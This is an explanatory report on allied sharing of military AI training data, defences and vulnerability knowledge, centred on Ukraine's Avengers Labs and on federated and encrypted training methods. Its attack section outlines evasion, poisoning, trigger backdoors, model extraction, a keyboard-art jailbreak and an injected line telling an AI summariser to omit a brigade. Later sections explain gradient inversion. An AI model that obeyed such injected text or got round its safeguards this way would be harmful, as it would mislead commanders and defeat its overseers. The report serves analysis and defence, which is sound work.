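# Sharing AI training data, adversarial defences and knowledge of AI vulnerabilities among allied governments

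## What could allied governments share about military AI, and with whom?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to sort information, such as by picking out vehicles in drone video, summarising long documents or predicting which engine will fail next. Some of this work now directly supports the use of force. In its war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to help rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

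Most states that field military AI expect to fight alongside others, and allies have long exchanged intelligence, equipment and access to test ranges. With AI, they could also share three less familiar things. The first is training data, the examples from which a model learns, such as labelled drone images. The second is defences, the methods that protect a model from deliberate attack. The third is knowledge of vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in a model, its data or its surrounding software that an attacker could use.

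### From a sensor recording to a model in the field

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) explains why military AI needs so much data, using the example of a model that finds surface-to-air missile sites in aerial images. To build such a model, drones, aircraft and satellites first photograph known missile sites and much else. Military sensors can produce large volumes of data. Lawfare reports that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day.

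The metadata in a raw recording can also reveal a sensor's strengths and weaknesses, since it may include details such as the image's spectral signature. States that share intelligence therefore often hand over only finished reports that omit these technical details, but allies cannot train an image classifier on those reports.

The next step is labelling, in which an analyst draws a box around each launcher and radar and records what it is. The result is a labelled dataset. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* describes one example, the annotated battlefield images and video in Ukraine's collection. A government can sometimes share labels without the images, because an ally that already owns the same commercial satellite images needs only the boxes and the names.

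Training turns the labelled images into a model. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and w for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's answer is f(x; w), and a loss function L measures how wrong that answer is. Training searches for the weights that minimise the average of L(f(x; w), y) over all the examples. The result is a file of weights, and an ally that receives this file has the model itself. The ally can run the model, examine it, and train it further on its own images, which is called fine-tuning.

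Testers then run the model on labelled images that were not used in training, and count the sites it missed and the false alarms it raised. An ally could receive the scores, the test images or time on the test range. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, points out that such tests show only how a system performs in the setting where it was tested. Access to a partner's unfamiliar terrain is therefore useful. But a detailed test report is awkward to share, because a missile crew could learn how to hide from a record that the model fails in snow or under netting.

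In the field, the model needs a steady supply of images in a format it can read. Developers use operators' corrections as new labels to retrain it. An ally does not need the model's weights at this stage. It could have query access, which means sending images to the model and getting answers back. It could also receive reports of failures in use, which may be the first sign of an attack on the model.

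### How an opponent can attack the model

The standard vocabulary for such attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its six authors include staff of both the American and the British government institutes for AI safety and security, so the document is itself a small example of allied sharing. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that is not yet law, cites the 2025 edition in its definition of an AI security vulnerability.

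Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as the missile-site classifier, from generative AI, such as chatbots. They sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, by what the attacker wants (to make the system unusable, to make it wrong, or to make it leak) and by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. This distinction matters for allies because much of what they could share would, if it leaked, move an opponent from black-box towards white-box knowledge.

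**Evasion** changes the input to a finished model so that the model misreads it. In the notation above, the attacker does not change the weights w but looks for a small change d to the image that makes f(x + d; w) wrong, while a person looking at x + d notices nothing odd. A missile crew might print a computed pattern on netting and drape it over the launcher so that the classifier outputs "farmland". Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, but researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. The attacker does not need access to the weights, since recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

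Much evasion is cruder than this. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. This is a civilian case, but it suggests that opponents without mathematical expertise could also attack military AI.

**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the pairs of x and y used for training. An opponent who breaks into an image store could relabel missile sites as warehouses, and the training program would fit the model to the wrong labels. Lin-Greenberg warns that a poisoned system could miss military targets or mistake civilian buildings for military ones. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up as a drop in test scores. Targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer only for a few chosen cases, is much harder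 to defend against.

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer giving a personal view in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of rivals' military models, and should expect the same in return. Conti says corrupted data would make misidentification more likely, but not certain.

A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off with a chosen trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing, so the model learned to connect the patch with that class. A military attacker might teach the classifier that any launcher with a white chevron on its roof is a lorry. The model performs normally until a chevron appears, so ordinary tests would not reveal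 the problem. The usual method is difficult because the attacker must control both part of the training data and, later, what the camera sees.

**Extraction** attacks take information out of a model instead of making it fail. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* explains that an attacker can steal a model by querying it repeatedly and using the answers as labels to train a copy. An opponent who captured a drone with the classifier still running could try this, then practise evasion on the copy, since a pattern that fools one model often fools another. Other extraction attacks target the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training set, and reconstruction tries to recover the data itself. An opponent who learned that the set included pictures of a certain submarine shelter would know that someone had photographed the shelter.

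The remaining attacks target generative AI. Headquarters might add an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads the classifier's detections alongside other reports and drafts a summary for the commander. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets the assistant to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In one published example, a chatbot blocked a forbidden word in plain text but supplied the harmful information when the attacker drew the word out of keyboard characters. An intruder with a stolen login might use a similar trick to get sabotage instructions that the assistant would otherwise refuse to give.

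**Prompt injection** puts an attacker's instructions in the text that a model processes. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't need to log in. For example, an opponent could plant a line in a document it expects the other side to capture, telling any AI system that reads it to leave a certain brigade out of the summary.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, asked experts how an adversary would most likely attack NATO's military AI. They named blinding sensors, flooding the algorithms with misinformation, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories, and they judged people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. These are opinions from interviews and a workshop, not a count of incidents, but they suggest that an alliance could harden every model it owns and still be unable to use them.

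### Counter-AI

Counter-AI is activity by a military or intelligence service to deceive, degrade or exploit an opponent's AI systems. The US Congress put a somewhat narrower definition in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, in a section that the legal database AGORA reproduces as *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. That definition covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate one, in order to subvert its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The 2026 Senate bill defines a different term, "adversarial-artificial intelligence", in almost the same words, so the terminology is not yet settled.

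The act uses the term defensively. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to set up a centre to help defence companies and the managers of national security systems guard against counter-AI. The agency now runs the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, whose stated aims include countering vulnerabilities that affect allies as well as the United States. It describes security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which corresponds to poisoning, evasion and extraction. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, focuses on offence instead, arguing that Australia should concentrate on breaking its adversaries' AI rather than building the best of its own. The same knowledge can be used for defence and offence. A government that finds a weakness in a widely used type of model can repair its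 own copy, attack a rival's, or try to do both before the rival notices.

### What happens to each when allies share it

Training data tends to become more valuable when allies pool it. More examples generally make a model more accurate, and allies see different things. A state that borders a shared rival, for example, may photograph equipment that its partners rarely encounter. Giving an ally a copy of the images does not make the owner's own model work any worse. However, the recordings reveal information about the sensors that made them, and one member's corrupted images could spread errors to every model trained on them.

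One common defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers generate misleading images, label them correctly and add them to the training set. This makes the model harder to fool, but usually less accurate on ordinary images. A defence can lose value when others know about it, because an attacker who knows which defence is in place can design around it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. However, some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, within stated limits, that does not depend on secrecy.

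Knowledge of a vulnerability is the most awkward of the three to share, because the details an ally's engineers need to reproduce and fix the fault are the same ones an opponent would want. A government can lower the resolution of an image before sharing it, and the image may still be good for training, but it is hard to remove the sensitive detail from a warning that a certain netting pattern hides a launcher from the classifier.

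### The circles in which allies cooperate

The smallest sharing arrangements are between two governments. The United States announced an AI partnership with Singapore in 2019 and had test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries by 2021. Stanley-Lockman explains that partners in these agreements can pay to use each other's test facilities.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. Its best-known project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but a second strand, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies, including AI.

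The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *The Path of Least Resistance*, Konaev and Chahal (2021) see it as a promising venue because its members already have procedures for exchanging sensitive data, though they expect its secrecy to keep joint research narrow.

NATO's founding treaty commits its 32 members to collective defence. They are the United States, Canada and 30 European states, the newest being Sweden, which joined in 2024. They differ widely in technical capacity and in how much secret material they see.

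The groups have overlapping but different memberships. Britain and the United States belong to all of them, Canada is outside AUKUS, and Australia is outside NATO. The United States may therefore be able to share a dataset with Britain and Australia but not with Canada or Germany.

Export controls, classification, privacy law and distrust hinder sharing in every circle. The United States controls the export of a weapon's technical data as well as the weapon itself, so an engineer may need a licence before showing a file to an allied colleague. A government that classifies a recording to protect its sensors must decide which allies, if any, may see it. Drone video can show faces, homes and number plates, and allies have different rules for handling personal data. Trust can fail even between formal allies. Lin-Greenberg notes that American officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam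 for fear of leaks to the North, and that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

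## Why do allies want each other's training data, and how does Ukraine provide it?

Few allied armed forces have recent recordings of a large conventional war, which they need to train models to recognise what appears in one. Even forces with many sensors can lack training data. US warships produce huge volumes of sensor data, but *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes a senior US Navy technologist who said that the fleet captures "minuscule percentages" of it and so cannot train models on it.

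### Why combat footage is hard to replace

Much of the demand comes from drone makers. Drones now cause more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, but a large share of their missions fail, often because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. A drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself does not need that link in the last part of its flight. To train the model that guides it, developers need footage of real strikes, including how vehicles and people try to escape. Filming an army's own tanks on a range is not enough, because the army can only guess how an enemy crew will behave under attack.

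Language models that help staff officers rank targets have a similar gap, since they learned mostly from the open internet.

Ukraine's footage may not stay so valuable, partly because it ages. C-UAS Hub, a site that covers defence against drones, reported in 2025 that drone designs in Ukraine change about every six weeks, so a model trained in spring may misidentify drones the following autumn. Tanks and howitzers change much more slowly, although their crews keep adding cages and netting.

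Another is that developers can generate synthetic data, such as computer-rendered images of a tank in any light or weather. Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that synthetic data is improving quickly, but judge that it cannot yet replace real data. They also accept that the United States and Israel have a good deal of their own combat data. But they say most of it comes from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents, whereas Ukraine's data shows conventional war against a large army, with widespread use of drones.

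That answer is convincing for an ally that expects to fight Russia on land, but weaker for other wars. The British government, for instance, lists hunting submarines in the North Atlantic as a future task for its drone swarms, but the published descriptions of Ukraine's dataset mention only land and air targets.

### Ukraine's two platforms

Ukraine runs the most developed scheme for giving allies access to combat data. It opened two training platforms to companies in 2026 and announced in November that it would merge them.

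Brave1 Dataroom came first. Hubina (2026), in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*, reported its launch on 20 January. Brave1 is Ukraine's defence innovation cluster. The American company Palantir supplied the platform's software. According to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the platform started with visual and thermal images of aerial targets for training interceptor drones. The images were especially of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukraine in large numbers. Only Ukrainian developers could apply, and they had to pass a security check.

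Avengers Labs is broader and is open to foreigners. The defence ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built it and also makes DELTA, the battle-management system that supplies most of the platform's data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones.

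On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which set the rules for outside access. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. At 25 frames a second, the five million frames would fill only about 56 hours of continuous video, while Steckler and Winter-Levy write of millions of hours of combat footage. The dataset averages a few hundred frames per flight at most. Much of its value therefore probably comes from its variety and labels, since anyone with enough drones can collect raw video, but labelling it requires people who know the battlefield.

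By September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and Ukrainian forces were using three of the resulting products in combat. On 26 November Brave1 announced that Avengers Labs would become the main platform and that Dataroom's users could move their work there. The news site LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026) reports that more than 150 developers used Dataroom, where they worked with over 1,000 interception models and trained almost 400 of them. UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat* instead reports that more than 130 companies created over 1,000 models. Neither report gives the number of models used in flight.

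### What the 70% detection rate leaves out

The Ukrainian ministry's main evidence for the quality of the data is a detection system that it trained on the Avengers dataset and runs inside DELTA. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. (The 100,000 streams are what the finished system watches. Some press reports present them as the monthly intake of the training archive, which is a different thing.)

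A detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the number of real targets found divided by the number of real targets present:

recall = found / (found + missed)

It contains no information about false alarms. For those one needs the precision, which is the share of the system's alerts that are correct:

precision = found / (found + false alarms)

Suppose a day's video shows 1,000 real targets and the system finds 700 of them. If it also marks 100 tractors and burnt-out wrecks as targets, 700 of its 800 alerts are right, and an operator can mostly trust it. If it marks 6,300 such objects, only one alert in ten is right. The detection rate, or recall, is 70% in both cases. Developers can usually raise recall by letting the system report objects it is less sure of, but this also produces more false alarms, so neither recall nor the share of correct alerts means much without the other. If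 a weapon selects its own target, a false alarm could lead it to attack a civilian car.

The ministry does not explain how it counted either. A tank may stay in view for hundreds of frames, and recognising it in only one could count as a success or as almost nothing, depending on the method. Someone also had to establish how many targets there were, and human reviewers miss well-hidden vehicles too. The ministry gives no breakdown by type of target, weather or camouflage, so an average of 70% could combine near-perfect results on tanks in open fields with poor results on infantry in woodland.

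The figure may still be correct, and a system in daily use on that scale is better evidence than a laboratory score. But a British or Danish buyer cannot tell from the figure how well a model trained on the same frames would perform when the buyer used it.

### What a foreign company has to do

The fullest public account of Resolution No. 310 is *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of new legislation by the Ukrainian law firm Asters. Together with the two governments' statements, it explains most of the procedure up to the start of training.

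1. The company applies. A Ukrainian firm sends the defence ministry a letter of proposal, with details of the company and its chief executive and proof that it is eligible, for example as an existing defence contractor. For foreigners, the resolution provides for access by another state's defence authorities under a treaty or an access agreement. British firms accordingly apply to their own defence ministry, which will admit up to 12 whose proposals meet both countries' requirements. Ukrainian officials have also said that international companies can use the platform, but it is unclear whether one could get in without its government's help.

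2. Officials check who owns it. The company must have no ties to Russia among its owners, beneficial owners or managers. It must own no business there, be under no international or Ukrainian sanctions, and neither be located nor operate in occupied territory. For direct applicants the ministry has 30 days to review a proposal. The resolution also excludes the defence authorities of some states altogether, including those with serious gaps in their controls on money laundering.

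3. The parties sign a licence. It is non-exclusive and must settle where and for how long the company may use the platform, what it must keep confidential, how Ukraine will monitor compliance, who is liable for a breach and whether subcontractors may take part. Ukrainian businesses pay nothing. There is no published price for foreign ones.

4. Ukraine clears the export. British companies get access only after Ukrainian export-control procedures, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

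5. The company trains its model on the platform. This is in-platform training, in which a partner trains on the data owner's computers and never receives the data. The resolution forbids any direct access that would let a user extract, copy or pass on the content. Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The mechanics are not public. Presumably the company uploads its code and an untrained or partly trained model, the platform runs the training, and the company sees test scores. How much of the footage its engineers can look at is an important practical question, because it is hard to repair a model's mistakes without seeing the images that caused them.

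6. The company takes the trained model away. This must happen in some form, since a drone cannot carry the platform with it and three products are already at the front. The public accounts do not describe it.

The gap at the last step matters most. Asters' summary mentions no rule on who owns a model that a foreign company has trained on Ukrainian frames, whether the Ukrainian ministry keeps a copy, or whether the company may sell the model to a third country. There is also no public description of an inspection before the weights leave, although trained weights can reveal something about the images used to train them.

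The resolution counts AI models developed within the project as military goods and lets the ministry export such goods with a permit from Ukraine's export-control service, so a trained model may need its own permit to leave the country. But as Asters describes it, that provision covers exports by the ministry, not by a foreign company that brought its own model. Ukraine's intellectual-property policy of April 2026 stresses that contracts should settle who owns the results of defence development, so the individual licences, which are not public, probably answer these questions.

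### The German, British and Danish agreements

Germany reached an agreement first. In April 2026, Ukraine announced that German partners would get battlefield data from DELTA and other military systems to train and improve their models, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Antoniuk does not say how the data would reach the German partners or whether they could keep it.

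Britain followed on 24 August, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a declaration in Kyiv. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* divides the work into three pillars. Under the first, the two governments are to develop models together, build secure routes for data and computing power, and jointly check that the systems work as intended. Under the second, companies are to develop and test systems for military problems that the governments have agreed on. Under the third, universities are to research autonomy, assurance, cyber security and synthetic data.

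The declaration covers safeguards in only a few lines. Cooperation will respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data", and safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls will follow national law. The two states may extend the results to trusted allies by mutual agreement, which implies that neither should share them alone. None of these terms is binding, because the declaration states that it creates no legal obligations. It also doesn't settle the hardest case, which is who owns a British company's model trained on Ukrainian frames, since each side could reasonably regard the model as its own asset.

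The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, names three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, for the first pilot projects. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that guards military bases against protesters and spies. It uses Ukrainian data, but the announcement does not specify which, and drone video is not an obvious source for training a cable sensor to detect footsteps. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither has much to do with recognising tanks, but Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reported that a defence source had told Janes, the defence publisher, that Britain was also considering the Avengers data for decision support and target identification.

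British ministers call their country the first foreign partner, despite the German agreement four months earlier. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had not let a foreign country use the platform on which it trains models. This explains most of the contradiction, as Britain is the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs. The wider British claim of "world-first access to real battlefield data" is inaccurate. Britain itself had signed a pact in June 2025 under which, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025), data sets from the Ukrainian front would feed into British production lines. Those data sets may have been mainly technical data about drones, not labelled images.

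The British competition opened on 25 September. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, it is for models that keep swarms working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. The topics include recognising targets, combining data from several sensors, and letting drones change their routes without a central controller. The ministry promised to choose the companies within weeks, but neither government appears to have named them by early December.

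Denmark joined on 18 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents* reported that the two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent and plan a joint working group, while the Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence signed a separate agreement for access to Avengers Labs. Ukrainian officials now say both Britain and Denmark can train and test models on the platform. There is no public report yet of a finished model from either country.

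### Does Ukraine keep its leverage?

Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that Ukraine keeps its bargaining power by granting access to its data instead of handing over copies. A country that hands over copies can bargain with them only once. Ukraine's partners need continued access, which a single centre in the defence ministry can change or withdraw. Because the war keeps producing new footage, a partner that leaves also loses the updates its models will need.

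This is true of the data but less clearly true of the models. Ukraine can stop a partner's next training run, but it cannot easily recall a model that is already in a British drone, and that model retains much of what the partner wanted from the frames. How soon the partner has to return depends on how fast the model goes out of date. Ageing reduces the data's long-term value, but it helps Ukraine here because it gives partners a reason to come back. A company that builds interceptors will need new images whenever Russia alters the Shahed, while one that only wants to recognise tanks and howitzers might manage for years with what it has already trained.

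The argument also depends on the war continuing. After a ceasefire the archive would still be useful, but there would be less new footage, so partners would lose less by leaving. The British partnership could also weaken Ukraine's position, because its research on synthetic data may help produce a substitute for the real footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy themselves warn that partners will invest in alternatives if Kyiv restricts access too tightly.

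It is hard to tell what Ukraine has gained from sharing the data so far. Britain promised help from its universities and technology companies, and agreed that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information on British components of the SCALP long-range missile so that Ukraine can assemble the missile locally. DroneXL (2026) treats the missile decision as part of what Britain gave in return for access to the data. The British announcement says only that the AI deal "comes after" that decision, and Britain was arming Ukraine long before Avengers Labs opened. At the Danish signing, the ministers also discussed faster delivery of air defence systems, but as part of support that Denmark had already allocated. Both cases fit the leverage argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that close supporters of Ukraine went on supporting it and got some useful data in return.

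The technology may be the more dependable benefit for Ukraine. British proposals have to meet Ukrainian requirements as well as British ones, so Ukraine could gain better drones even if sharing the data doesn't change any political decisions in Britain.

A harder test would be a partner whose support is in doubt. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that Kyiv's immediate goal is to keep American military aid, but concede that Ukraine could not credibly threaten to cut off such a powerful partner. When Ukraine announced the merger of its platforms in November, it named Britain and Denmark as the foreign partners in Avengers Labs, not the United States.

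## Can allies train a model together without handing over their data?

Ukraine's platforms suit cases where one country owns the footage and others want it. Often, though, each ally holds some useful recordings and none wants to give them up. One worry is that sharing them would expose a sensor's quality. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) gives two further reasons not to share: a picture can reveal where the camera was, and a slow satellite link may not carry raw video. Each ally would still gain from a model trained on everyone's images.

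Engineers have several ways to train such a model, which differ mainly in what each party ends up knowing.

| Method | What changes hands | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | The images | The recipient learns everything in them and can keep it |
| In-platform training | The partner's model goes in and comes out trained | The partner learns what the model and its test scores reveal; the data owner may be able to inspect the model |
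| Federated learning | Model updates, in every round | Whoever combines the updates can study them; every ally gets the joint model |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted images, sent to a protected part of a processor | Only the trained model, if the hardware is sound |
| Encrypted computation | Encrypted or split-up numbers | Only the trained model, if the parties holding the pieces or keys do not collude |
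| Synthetic data | Artificial images, or a statistical description of real ones | Whatever the imitation preserves |

All six methods produce a trained model, and none of them by itself hides what the model's weights reveal about its training data to whoever holds it. The US defence department faces the same problem at home. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, it wants to train copies of companies' language models in accredited data centres, on material such as surveillance reports. The department would keep the data, and company staff would rarely see it. But the training would embed some of the intelligence in the models, which raises the legal question of whether a model inherits the classification of its data.

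### Enclaves, encrypted computation and synthetic data

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and unreadable even to the machine's administrator. To train a model in one, three allies would first agree on a training program. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and each ally checks this against the version it approved before sending the key that decrypts its images. The program decrypts the images inside the enclave, trains on them and releases only the model's weights.

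An enclave is fast enough for real training, but the allies have to trust the chip's maker and whoever houses the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for instance by timing operations or tapping the connection to memory. American companies design most data-centre processors, so an enclave may not reassure an ally whose main worry is American access.

Encrypted computation relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and gives the pieces to different computers. If one ally holds the number 8 and another holds 5, the first might split 8 into 21 and −13, and the second might split 5 into −6 and 11. One computer adds 21 and −6 to get 15, and the other adds −13 and 11 to get −2. Adding those two results gives 13, the sum of the original numbers, though neither computer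 received the 8 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the computers must exchange messages, and training an image classifier takes an enormous number of multiplications.

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer work on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the key holder can decrypt. Each operation takes far longer than on unencrypted numbers. Both techniques therefore suit small models, or one step of a larger process, better than training on millions of frames.

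*On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) argues that such tools would let allies cooperate without having to trust each other as much. Bogdanov works for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops such tools. The paper mentions a Cybernetica project, funded by the US Navy's research office, to build allied AI systems on cryptographic protocols. But Bogdanov proposes two modest pilots, one to exchange warnings of cyberattacks and the other to combine health statistics.

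Allies can avoid sending real images by training on synthetic data. A US-British research programme called DAIS developed a method in which each partner describes the statistical distribution of its data and a server generates artificial samples to train on. DAIS's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing* reports that the resulting model performs as well as one trained on the pooled data. The partners only have to communicate once, which helps when links are poor. But the description reveals information about the data, so a partner that wants to hide how often it films a certain region would have to leave that out.

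Developers can also render images from scratch. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes software from the French company AI Verse that produces labelled battlefield scenes and imitates a particular sensor's infrared response, lens distortion and motion blur. This realism makes the images useful for training, but images that closely imitate a secret camera also reveal a good deal about it to an ally.

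### Federated learning, round by round

In federated learning, several parties train one model by exchanging model updates and keep their data at home. Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed the standard method in 2017 for data on mobile phones. With three allies it would work like this:

1. The allies agree on a model design, a list of labels and someone to run a central server. The server sends each of them the same starting weights.
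2. Each ally trains the model on its own images for a while, which moves the weights in a slightly different direction in each country.
3. Each ally sends its new weights to the server. The images stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights, sends the result back to everyone, and the next round begins.

The average gives each ally influence in proportion to its data. If ally k has n_k training examples and arrives at the weight w_k, and n is the total number of examples, the joint weight is

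w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Take a single weight, and allies with 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 labelled frames whose local training gave it the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The joint value is

w = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.59

A plain average would have been 0.50, so the largest contributor pulled the result towards its own value. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model, and a small image detector has millions. But counting frames is a crude way to measure a contribution, because an ally with 50,000 frames of the same road would outweigh one with 20,000 varied scenes.

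*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) tested how much accuracy allies might lose by not pooling their images, using drone images of seven military classes, including tanks, artillery, radars and soldiers. The company divided one public dataset among four simulated drones, giving each a different mix of targets. It scored the models by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more targets with fewer false alarms. Its best model scored 0.47 on average when each drone trained alone, 0.71 with federated learning and 0.73 with all the images in one place.

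Results varied by type of equipment, with federated training scoring about the same as pooling on artillery (both 0.77) but lower on radars (0.60 against 0.68). Sherpa.ai sells federated learning software, so it has an interest in a good result. The test was also easy, because all four shares came from the same dataset and so had the same labelling rules and similar cameras. Real allies would have different labelling rules and cameras.

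### The American and British work on mismatched partners

DAIS had already worked on that problem. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, summarised its research, which the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry sponsored. They describe two ways for a coalition to learn together. In data-sharing mode, the partners send their training data, or a compressed summary of it, to one or more members with enough computing power to train the model. In model-sharing mode, each partner trains at home and a server fuses the models. (Verma and colleagues call both modes federated learning. Most people now use the term only when the data stays put, as in the definition that the EU's data protection supervisor gives in EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025).)

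Joint training is harder when partners label the same things differently. One army may use the label "self-propelled gun" where another uses "tracked artillery", and a model trained on both would treat them as separate classes. In the DAIS design, each partner sends the server a description of its data, and the server returns rules for converting file formats and renaming labels. Renaming works when two labels mean the same thing, but not when one ally has marked every lorry as "vehicle" and another has separated fuel tankers from troop carriers. The first ally never recorded that distinction, so somebody would have to relabel its images.

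Skewed data is harder to fix. If one partner has seen mostly tanks and another mostly boats, each model will be poor at the other's subject, and averaging their weights may give a model that is poor at both. Verma and colleagues offer two remedies:

- The partners exchange a small number of examples, so that each trains on at least a few of everything.
- The partners record the range of conditions for which each model has training data, and combine models only where those ranges overlap. In an example with three partners, this produces five models and a selector that picks one for each input.

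They illustrated both remedies with a toy problem in which three sites had measured the same electronic component under different conditions. Simple averaging missed the component's true behaviour, while both remedies came reasonably close. The second remedy only works when engineers can clearly identify the boundaries, which usually means that the input is a short list of measurements. For raw drone images, allies would have to use the first remedy, which requires them to share some of the images.

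Ordinary averaging requires all partners to use the same model design and finish each round together, so those with fast computers have to wait for those with slow ones. To avoid this wait, DAIS developed an alternative in which each site trains fully on its own data and the partners average their weights in turn.

### Hiding each ally's update from the server

In basic federated learning, whoever runs the server sees every ally's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates.

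Each pair of allies secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the example above, the three weighted contributions were 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04. Call the allies A, B and C, and suppose A and B share the mask 0.31, A and C share 0.52, and B and C share 0.27. They send:

- A: 0.40 + 0.31 + 0.52 = 1.23
- B: 0.15 − 0.31 + 0.27 = 0.11
- C: 0.04 − 0.52 − 0.27 = −0.75

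The server adds these up and gets 0.59, the correct average, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range of numbers so that a masked update looks like noise. They also need a way to recover when an ally's connection drops, since its masks would otherwise stay in the total.

Phone companies can use secure aggregation with thousands of participants, but an alliance may have very few. Any ally can subtract its own update from the total, which in a two-member alliance reveals the other's update exactly. With three members, as in AUKUS, any two could combine their updates to work out the third's. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to spot an ally, or an intruder in its network, who sends a harmful update, because nobody can inspect the updates individually.

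### What the updates still reveal

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the model update they produced. The simplest case involves a single artificial neuron in the model's first layer. The neuron multiplies the image x by its weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes on the result only if it is positive. Suppose just one image in a batch activates this neuron. The update signal, or gradient, for the neuron's weights is then c × x, and the gradient for its bias is c, where c measures how strongly the neuron affected the error. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, the original image.

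This used to work poorly on large batches, because most neurons respond to several images at once. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers one image, then subtracts its contribution from all the other gradients. Some neurons that had responded to two images now have only one left, so the attacker can recover that one too and repeat the process. A server operator who only watched an honest training round recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128.

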